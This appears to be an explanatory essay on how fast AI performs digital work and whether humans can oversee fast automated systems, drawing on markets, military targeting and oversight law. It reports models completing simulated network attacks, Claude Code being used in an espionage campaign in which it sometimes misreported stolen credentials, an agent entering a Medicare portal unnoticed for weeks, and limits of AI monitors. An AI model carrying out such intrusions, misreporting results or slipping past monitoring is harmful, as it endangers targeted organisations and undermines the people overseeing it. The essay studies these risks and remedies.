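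Some machine-checked proofs have already passed ordinary peer review. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes work by the start-up Axiom, whose founding mathematician, Ken Ono, says its system has sometimes gone from an open problem to a complete, verified proof in about 24 hours. Outsiders can check that a published Lean proof is valid by rerunning it, but it is much harder for them to check how long the system took to produce it.

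### Breaking into a network

An attacker on a computer network also finds out quickly whether a step worked, such as whether a stolen password opens an account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures this kind of work with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and spans about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

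AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete attacks by a model, in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with AISI's American counterpart, gives results from the summer. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

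| Model | Results published in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 |
| The two best closed models (not named) | July | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to let anyone download the model's weights. An attacker can repeat an attack that succeeds one time in ten, and if attempts were independent, 22 of them would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Attempts can also be cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a full attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

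Repeated attempts are much riskier on a real network than in The Last Ones, because each failure may alert somebody. The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and a model loses nothing by setting off alarms. It was also built with a route to the goal. If a security team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, independently of the others, an attacker who performed every step correctly would finish unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time.

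AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger protections and no planted route, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. In December it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

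Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a cost of $168, and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, at $429. These speeds are unremarkable, and the larger advantage is that an attacker could start a hundred such runs against a hundred companies without hiring any experts.

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but it had no security staff to investigate alarms. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main defences against password theft. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security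 team.

Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A small firm with no security staff resembles the simulation in the most important respect, because nobody is watching either network. The tests are weak evidence of whether an attack would succeed against a bank whose staff watch its network around the clock.

### Writing software and releasing it

A programmer can test code in minutes, but a program is of little use until other people approve it, release it and start using it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week one year earlier.

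The tools came in three generations. The first completed lines as a programmer typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside the programmer, and the third took a task and worked on it alone. Developers who had adopted all three increased their output by the following factors:

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
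| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found a gain of 180 per cent in coding activity, measured by commits, but only 30 per cent in releases. They explain the difference by how poorly one stage of the work substitutes for the next. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, at 0.25. At zero, extra code would be worthless without extra human effort to match.

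If the two inputs have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>,

where *X* is the work that arrives from the earlier stage and *H* is the human effort at the next one. Both start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI doubles *X* and people work no harder, output rises to 1.21. If AI multiplies *X* by ten, output reaches 1.26, and no amount of additional code takes it any higher. Like Amdahl's law, the formula sets a ceiling. The equal weights are only an example, so the ceiling for a real company could be much higher or lower.

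Counting releases may understate the gain, because one release can contain far more than another. The whole 11-day translation of Bun, for example, could reach users in a single release. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at public releases on Apple's App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. Total use is a demanding test, since people have limited time for apps and a good new one may replace an old one. But a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either many of them are poor or people need longer to find the good ones, and the data can't show which.

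Figures for a single period can also make an old trend look like an effect of AI. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) looks at packages of code for the programming language Python. Packages created in 2014 had six releases in their first year. The number had reached ten by 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed, and was about 13 for packages created after ChatGPT appeared.

### A company that doubled its output

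*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company's push to speed up its work with AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged, or accepted into the company's code, within 12 months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than an average.

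Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate was that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. They could not assign AI tools at random, and other methods gave smaller estimates.

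The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Developers also produced more new features and bug fixes, so they weren't just adding routine changes.

The gains took time to appear, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Developers submitted about 12 per cent more pull requests when they first started using AI, and took roughly nine months to reach twice their earlier rate. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in newer projects, while in projects begun before 2022 the estimated increase was 12 per cent and could have been due to chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

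The company completed far more changes, but individual changes took longer. Pull requests marked as AI-written took about 22 per cent longer from first edit to completion than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after allowing for size. A customer waiting for a particular repair might therefore wait longer.

The company accepted 85 per cent of pull requests at the end of the study, down from 91 per cent before, and did not reverse accepted changes more often. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not rule out code that works today but is hard to maintain, or faults that nobody has found yet.

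### AI research

Faster AI research would have wider effects than faster app development, because it could speed up every other field. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. But in a September system card, a document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Both findings are self-reported.

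They are compatible because writing code takes up only part of researchers' time. If researchers spent 30 per cent of their time writing code and Claude made that part ten times faster, their work overall would go 1.37 times as fast. They would still have to choose experiments, wait for chips to run them and work out what the results mean. Even a speed-up of less than two can matter a great deal. At 1.5 times the old pace, a company would make three years' progress in two.

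Such gains might also build on themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's output helps to improve its successor, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI alone is enough to make progress speed up, without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing. Most technologies have feedback loops, since engineers design new computers on old ones. The paper notes that some writers have assumed that fully automating AI research would automatically produce a self-sustaining acceleration. It instead derives conditions for one from how strongly each input affects the next.

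Even full automation of research might not make progress accelerate. Suppose each doubling of AI ability makes research 2<sup>*a*</sup> times as productive, but also leaves harder problems, which reduce the rate of progress by a factor of 2<sup>*b*</sup>. If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, each doubling slows progress by 13 per cent. If *a* is 0.7 instead, each doubling speeds it up by 15 per cent.

AI companies have also been buying many more chips, so rapid progress alone does not show which of these cases is closer to the truth. A company could test this by holding computing and staff constant while its models improved, but it would have little commercial reason to do so.

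### Novices in a laboratory

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing experimental procedures, and solving laboratory problems. None of these tests requires the manual skill needed for laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do the physical work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without language models. The novices then attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the main stages of building a virus from genetic material.

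About four people (5.2 per cent) in the group with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the group without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could also have made success less likely. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

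The trial measured how many people succeeded rather than how fast they worked, and it used models from mid-2025. Newer models might help more, and experienced scientists might benefit in other ways, such as choosing better experiments. The trial's results still support Kelly's point that written knowledge is only part of laboratory work.

### Whether AI is taking over the slow steps

The evidence from public software fits the sceptics' prediction best. AI has multiplied the amount of code, but the effect shrinks at each stage before the code reaches users. The laboratory trial is also consistent with the prediction, but its estimates are too uncertain to confirm it. Anthropic's statements fit too, but they come from one company with an interest in how people see its progress.

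Mathematics and attacks on poorly defended networks fit Dasey and Cotra's view better. In both, the work is digital and a computer can quickly check whether it has succeeded. But the sceptics' argument still applies when someone puts a mathematical result to physical use. An engineer who uses a new theorem to design a better aircraft wing, for example, will have to build and test the wing.

The dividing line may move if AI takes over the slow steps as well. Lean has already done this to much of the refereeing in mathematics. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Automatic reviews made up much of the difference:

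| Share of pull requests that received | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |

The other human reviews were approvals without comment. The company therefore kept up partly by letting AI do the checking and partly by checking less carefully. An AI reviewer can find a coding error, but unlike Lean it can't guarantee that there are none.

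Similar changes are happening elsewhere. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people at 224 organisations working on AI reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific users account for most of it. For a group the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

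Some slow steps are harder to hand over to AI than others. An AI reviewer can approve a new app in minutes, but it can't make people want the app, and better software doesn't make cells grow faster. Companies control their own approvals, so they will probably automate those first.

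## Whether people can still intervene in time

A company that lets AI approve its work removes some of the people who could have stopped a mistake. This matters more if those people could have noticed the problem, decided what to do and acted before the harm became irreversible. Financial markets have the longest record of emergencies in which people had to intervene quickly, because traders used fast programs to place orders long before anyone sold AI agents.

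### Thirteen minutes in May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). It traces the crash to an investment company that set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts rise and fall with the S&P 500 index, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

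Its program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. That rule makes sense if heavy trading means many people want to buy. But much of the trading came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

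Suppose the market trades 100,000 contracts in one minute and the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyers have appeared.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The company's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini has fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's offers to buy remain. The exchange pauses trading |
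| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| 2:51 | The program stops selling, in a market that is now rising |
| 3:08 | Most prices are close to their earlier level |

People had thirteen minutes, which was enough time to notice the fall but not to work out its cause. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) triggered the pause at 2:45:28, which lasted only five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program continued for more than five minutes after the pause.

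In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few contracts at each price before slower traders could reach them. They argue that a short pause helps because it ends the race to trade first and lets offers to buy build up before trading restarts. A single recovery after a pause is weak evidence, since the price might have recovered anyway, but their argument would explain how a pause too short for human thought could work.

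The pause applied only to the E-mini, and many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Because an exchange can reverse a sale, people had hours to repair this part of the damage, though it had happened in minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

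The trading firm Knight Capital had more warning but no automatic way to stop trading. On 1 August 2012, according to the SEC (2013), its system sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. A faulty software update in July 2012 had brought back into use a function that Knight no longer used but had never deleted. A change to the software in 2005 had left that function unable to recognise when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

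Knight acquired several billion dollars' worth of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them.

Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that orders kept going out while technicians looked for the fault. Staff acted quickly, but on a wrong diagnosis. The SEC's formal order records that one attempted repair made matters worse because they removed the new code from seven servers where it was working properly.

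An automatic limit could have stopped the orders without anyone first having to find the fault. If the unwanted shares had built up evenly to $5 billion, a rule that blocked new orders at $100 million would have taken effect in under a minute. Knight had a tool that measured its financial risk but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

### Crashes that end before anyone sees them

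Some price movements are too short for anyone to intervene. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. They counted cases where, within 1.5 seconds, a price moved at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. They found 18,520, more than ten for every trading day. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds, whereas a chess grandmaster, they note, needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate.

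The shortest events were the most common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. The pattern of sizes changed for events shorter than about a second. Johnson and colleagues interpret this change as a shift from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone. They developed the same idea in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013).

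The proposed explanation is that very fast programs have to be simple, so many of them do the same thing. In the model, a program that looks at the last *m* price moves can follow one of 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> strategies. With *m* = 2 there are only eight strategies, so if 1,000 programs were trading, about 125 would follow each one and tend to buy or sell together. With *m* = 12 there are 8,192 strategies, and few programs would share one. The paper's formulas give typical price swings seven to ten times as large with *m* = 2 as with *m* = 12.

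The data do not identify the traders, so they cannot show that crowding caused the events. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) attribute such events mainly to liquidity, the supply of offers available to trade against. If few people are offering to buy, one large sell order can push the price down several steps at once, whether or not other programs join in. Henrichs and colleagues agree that fast trading makes intervening extremely difficult.

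Johnson and colleagues suggest that these tiny crashes may have been early cracks in the financial system, because the ten most affected shares all belonged to financial institutions. But bank shares were unusually volatile during the financial crisis, so the crashes and the crisis could have had the same cause. Many of the price jumps also reversed almost immediately, so although people could not have intervened, in most cases they probably didn't need to.

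### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker stops trading when prices cross a threshold that people set in advance. American exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of 1987. In the current version, a computer checks the S&P 500 every second, and a fall of 7 per cent from the previous day's close halts trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent halts it again, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The first two halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m. The older version did not halt trading during the flash crash because its first threshold was 10 per cent and the market did not fall quite that far.

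Market-wide circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On 16 March, the market had fallen far enough to trigger a halt one second after it opened. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm, based partly on evidence that prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. However, exchanges and trading firms wrote the report, and the market may have calmed down without the halts.

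*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes around the halts with changes elsewhere, which is a better test. Prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but more people bought the shares that had fallen hardest, and overall the halts stabilised the market.

A breaker can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent, if traders rush to sell before it halts trading. This is called the magnet effect. China introduced market-wide breakers in January 2016 and suspended them after four days because many people blamed them for panic selling, according to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found no such rush before the American halts of 2020. China's lower threshold may explain part of the difference. Its first halt came at a fall of 5 per cent, so an ordinary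 bad day was more likely to bring the market close to a halt.

The 2020 halts also included a slow human step. The CME did not receive the automatic signal that stopped the stock exchanges. Its staff waited on a conference call, heard that the breaker had tripped and halted trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in that time. The staff knew what was coming and had already agreed what to do, so a minute is close to the fastest people can do this by hand.

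Halting trading in part of a market can disrupt the rest. On 24 August 2015, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the shares held by certain funds from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without those prices, nobody could tell what the funds were worth, and the funds' own prices fell sharply. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in 327 funds and similar products. Market-wide halts also do not apply before the market opens or after it closes, as the trading firm Optiver points out in *Market-wide circuit breakers*. They would not have saved Knight either, because the market was trading mostly normally while the firm was going bankrupt.

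### Choosing targets faster

Armies usually have a person approve each target an AI system suggests before a weapon hits it, because an air strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade. The best-reported figures on how long that person takes come from 2023 and 2024.

Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that an AI system had produced 100 new targets a day in Gaza, where intelligence officers had once produced about 50 a year. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine* reported, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers said the military knew from a sample that the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

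One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could approve 37,000 targets in 206 hours. At half an hour each, this would take more than nine years of full-time work. If the error rate were 10 per cent, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked, and checking the target's sex would catch very few of them.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that analysts must verify each target independently. Both accounts may be partly true, because officers under pressure do not always follow the rules.

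The American military uses a system called Maven, which combines images and other data on one screen. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a targeting officer could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. These figures do not show whether the officer checked less carefully or spent less time switching between screens.

The military case for speed is strongest in defence. The crew of an anti-missile battery may have less than a minute before a missile lands, and the people they are protecting could die while the crew waits for a senior officer's approval. Attackers face a similar problem with mobile launchers, which may leave before a slow process has finished. Supporters add that faster searching could give officers more time to think. If AI reduces the search for a target from six hours to one, staff could spend the other five checking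 the target.

People will intervene in time only if commanders want better-checked targets more than they want extra ones. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) reports that AI is now part of command systems, early-warning networks and autonomous weapons, and that it puts commanders under pressure to act faster than their experience allows. Mackiewicz warns that when people trust a tool beyond its tested reliability, errors spread through the whole process. An officer who rejects a recommendation has to justify the delay, while one who accepts it can cite the machine's judgement.

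In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The Patriot operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust it. They had the authority to stop it from firing, but little time or independent information to decide whether they should.

Mackiewicz wants rules that require a person to verify lethal action, particularly where civilians may die, and independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI. Verification alone may not be enough, because people can misidentify targets too. One incident he lists is the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The targeting system directed the aircraft to an open field, but the crew picked out the hospital by eye because it resembled the building in their orders. The military's investigation put much of the blame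 on human error.

### Who decides on nuclear weapons

Several nuclear powers have publicly committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use them. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are political statements without inspections, and Russia did not join either.

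The word "informing" matters because a president may be free to decide but have only a few minutes and a machine's warning to go on. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The 2024 statement would allow a government to replace an officer like Petrov with software, as long as a person still made the final decision.

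### An espionage campaign with a few human decisions

Anthropic described a different division of labour in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). In mid-September 2025, the company had detected a group using its programming tool Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic called it GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

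Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people made only four to six important decisions in each campaign. The human operators chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to take. The AI could work for hours between decisions that took people minutes. The group therefore gained most of the speed of a fully automatic attack while still directing it.

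The system sent thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic had first written "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later. A person could not type requests that fast, but ordinary computer networks handle several a second all the time, so the traffic might not have looked unusual to a victim.

Claude's mistakes also slowed its operators down. It sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. Anthropic calls such mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

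Outside specialists said the report contained too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told *Ars Technica* that he did not believe attackers could get such good work out of models that frustrated everyone else. Nobody outside Anthropic can check the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent, and the company sells AI for defence as well as the model the attackers used.

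These objections to the exact percentage are strong. They are weaker against the general claim than they were in 2025, because AISI has since watched newer models complete long attacks on simulated networks without human help. Those results make Anthropic's description more plausible but don't confirm it.

The defenders worked far more slowly. Anthropic took ten days to establish how large the operation was, and during that time it closed the group's accounts and informed the affected organisations. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the data and would presumably have taken longer without it.

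### Twelve weeks in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, after at least six weeks, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, after 12 weeks.

A slower agent would have made no difference here. If it had taken a day to do what it did in a minute, the company would still have found out weeks later. This also applies, to a lesser extent, to the Hugging Face incident, in which nine days passed before anyone identified the agents' owner.

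At least ten days also passed between OpenAI's discovery and the government's. A firm deadline for telling the owners of an affected system would have shortened this part of the delay, while better monitoring would not have, because the company already had the information. Such a deadline matters most when private records are at risk, because people who know their records were copied can still guard against fraud, even though the records can't be made secret again.

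### When human oversight works

Even with enough time, people may be unable to correct an AI system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that someone who is responsible for a system but lacks the understanding or control to correct it provides only an illusion of control. The legal scholar Ben Green reached a similar conclusion in 2022 after examining 41 policies on government algorithms. He found that people were mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies assigned to them, and that the policies could make flawed systems look safe.

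Gaube and colleagues describe three forms of successful oversight, in order of difficulty:

- **Handover:** a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its ability.
- **Error detection:** a person finds the system's mistakes and overrides them.
- **Synergy:** a person corrects the mistakes and leaves good answers alone, so that the two together do better than either would separately.

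An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is supposed to catch the system's errors. To do that, the officer would need evidence from another source, which takes time to find and read.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from slower oversight, in which developers study results over days or weeks and redesign the system. Slower oversight could have prevented Knight Capital's loss. Nobody could have reviewed 1,500 orders a second, but an engineer could have deleted the unused function that caused the loss at any time in the preceding seven years.

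The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in critical infrastructure. Companies must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that people tend to trust automatic recommendations too much
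- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse that output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The article applies a stricter rule to systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These requirements match much of what the research recommends. However, Article 14 does not set a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of decisions per person, so a company could provide a stop button that nobody has time to press. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include trading.

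### Matching the remedy to the harm

Automatic limits work best when the harm can be counted. Knight's losses were in dollars, so a dollar limit would have caught them whatever the cause. A company can also cap how much an agent spends or how many computers it contacts. But a limit on requests would have worked poorly against GTG-1002, because honest programmers also send Claude several requests a second. Such a limit can also miss serious harm, since an agent may need only one request to copy a confidential file.

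Required delays can serve two purposes. A 15-minute trading halt gives people time to think. The American stock exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which is far too short for anyone to think but removes most of the reward for being a few microseconds faster than everyone else. In 2015, the economist Eric Budish and colleagues proposed going further, with auctions that collect all orders for a fraction of a second and then match them at a single price, so that traders compete on price instead of speed. Delay is a good remedy when waiting is safe, as it is for most bank transfers but not for a crew facing an incoming missile.

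If staff already have the authority to stop a system, they don't lose time asking for permission. At Knight's rate of loss, a five-minute call to a director would have cost about $50 million. Staff must also recognise when to use that authority. OpenAI's staff had an early alert before the Hugging Face attack but saw no need to stop the test. People also need to know that they will not lose their jobs over a false alarm, or they will wait until they are certain.

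Requiring human approval only for irreversible steps makes careful review practical. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, 20 of which cannot be undone, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every action would take 208 eight-hour workdays for each day the agent runs, while reviewing only the 20 irreversible ones would take three hours and 20 minutes.

Military targeting already officially follows the rule that a person must approve each irreversible step, in this case each strike, but the rule fails when there are too many strikes to review carefully. Ten officers who each work eight hours a day and spend half an hour on each target can review 160 targets a day. If the system suggests 500 a day and commanders expect an answer on each, the officers have less than ten minutes per target. To keep the review meaningful, commanders would have to limit strikes to the number the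 officers can review carefully and accept that some suggestions will go unused.

AI monitors can check every action, but they produce false alarms. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a day and ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 will raise about 1,010 alarms, of which about ten are real. At five minutes each, people would need 84 hours to review a day's alarms. The monitor could instead pause flagged actions automatically so that people can review the most serious ones first. Pausing does little damage if most of the flagged actions can wait, but people would still not review the harmful actions that the monitor fails to flag.

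### Rivals who do not slow down

All of these remedies slow systems down somewhat, so a firm or country that adopts them may lose ground to one that does not. In markets, shared rules seem to limit this problem. Anyone who trades on an American exchange has to obey its circuit breakers, and brokers have to follow the SEC's rule on risk controls, which it adopted in 2010 and first enforced against Knight. No trader gains by ignoring a halt, because there is nobody to trade with. Knight's loss also shows that an unchecked system can be a bigger danger to its owner than a slightly faster rival.

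No outside body can pause spies and armies the way an exchange can pause trading. A government can require its own AI agents to wait for approval, but it can't impose the same delay on attackers such as GTG-1002. Defenders can reduce this disadvantage by letting software act immediately where mistakes are easy to undo. A program may safely disconnect a suspicious computer from a hospital's office network in a second, since staff can reconnect it later, but a person should decide whether to disconnect the machines in intensive care.

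The other way to deal with an AI's speed is to limit the harm done if people respond late. A company with good backups can recover a database that an agent deletes, so it has days to respond instead of seconds. Nuclear powers have long used the same idea. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its bases on land, so its leaders do not have to launch on a warning that may be false. They have this option without faster computers, although they might still choose not to wait.
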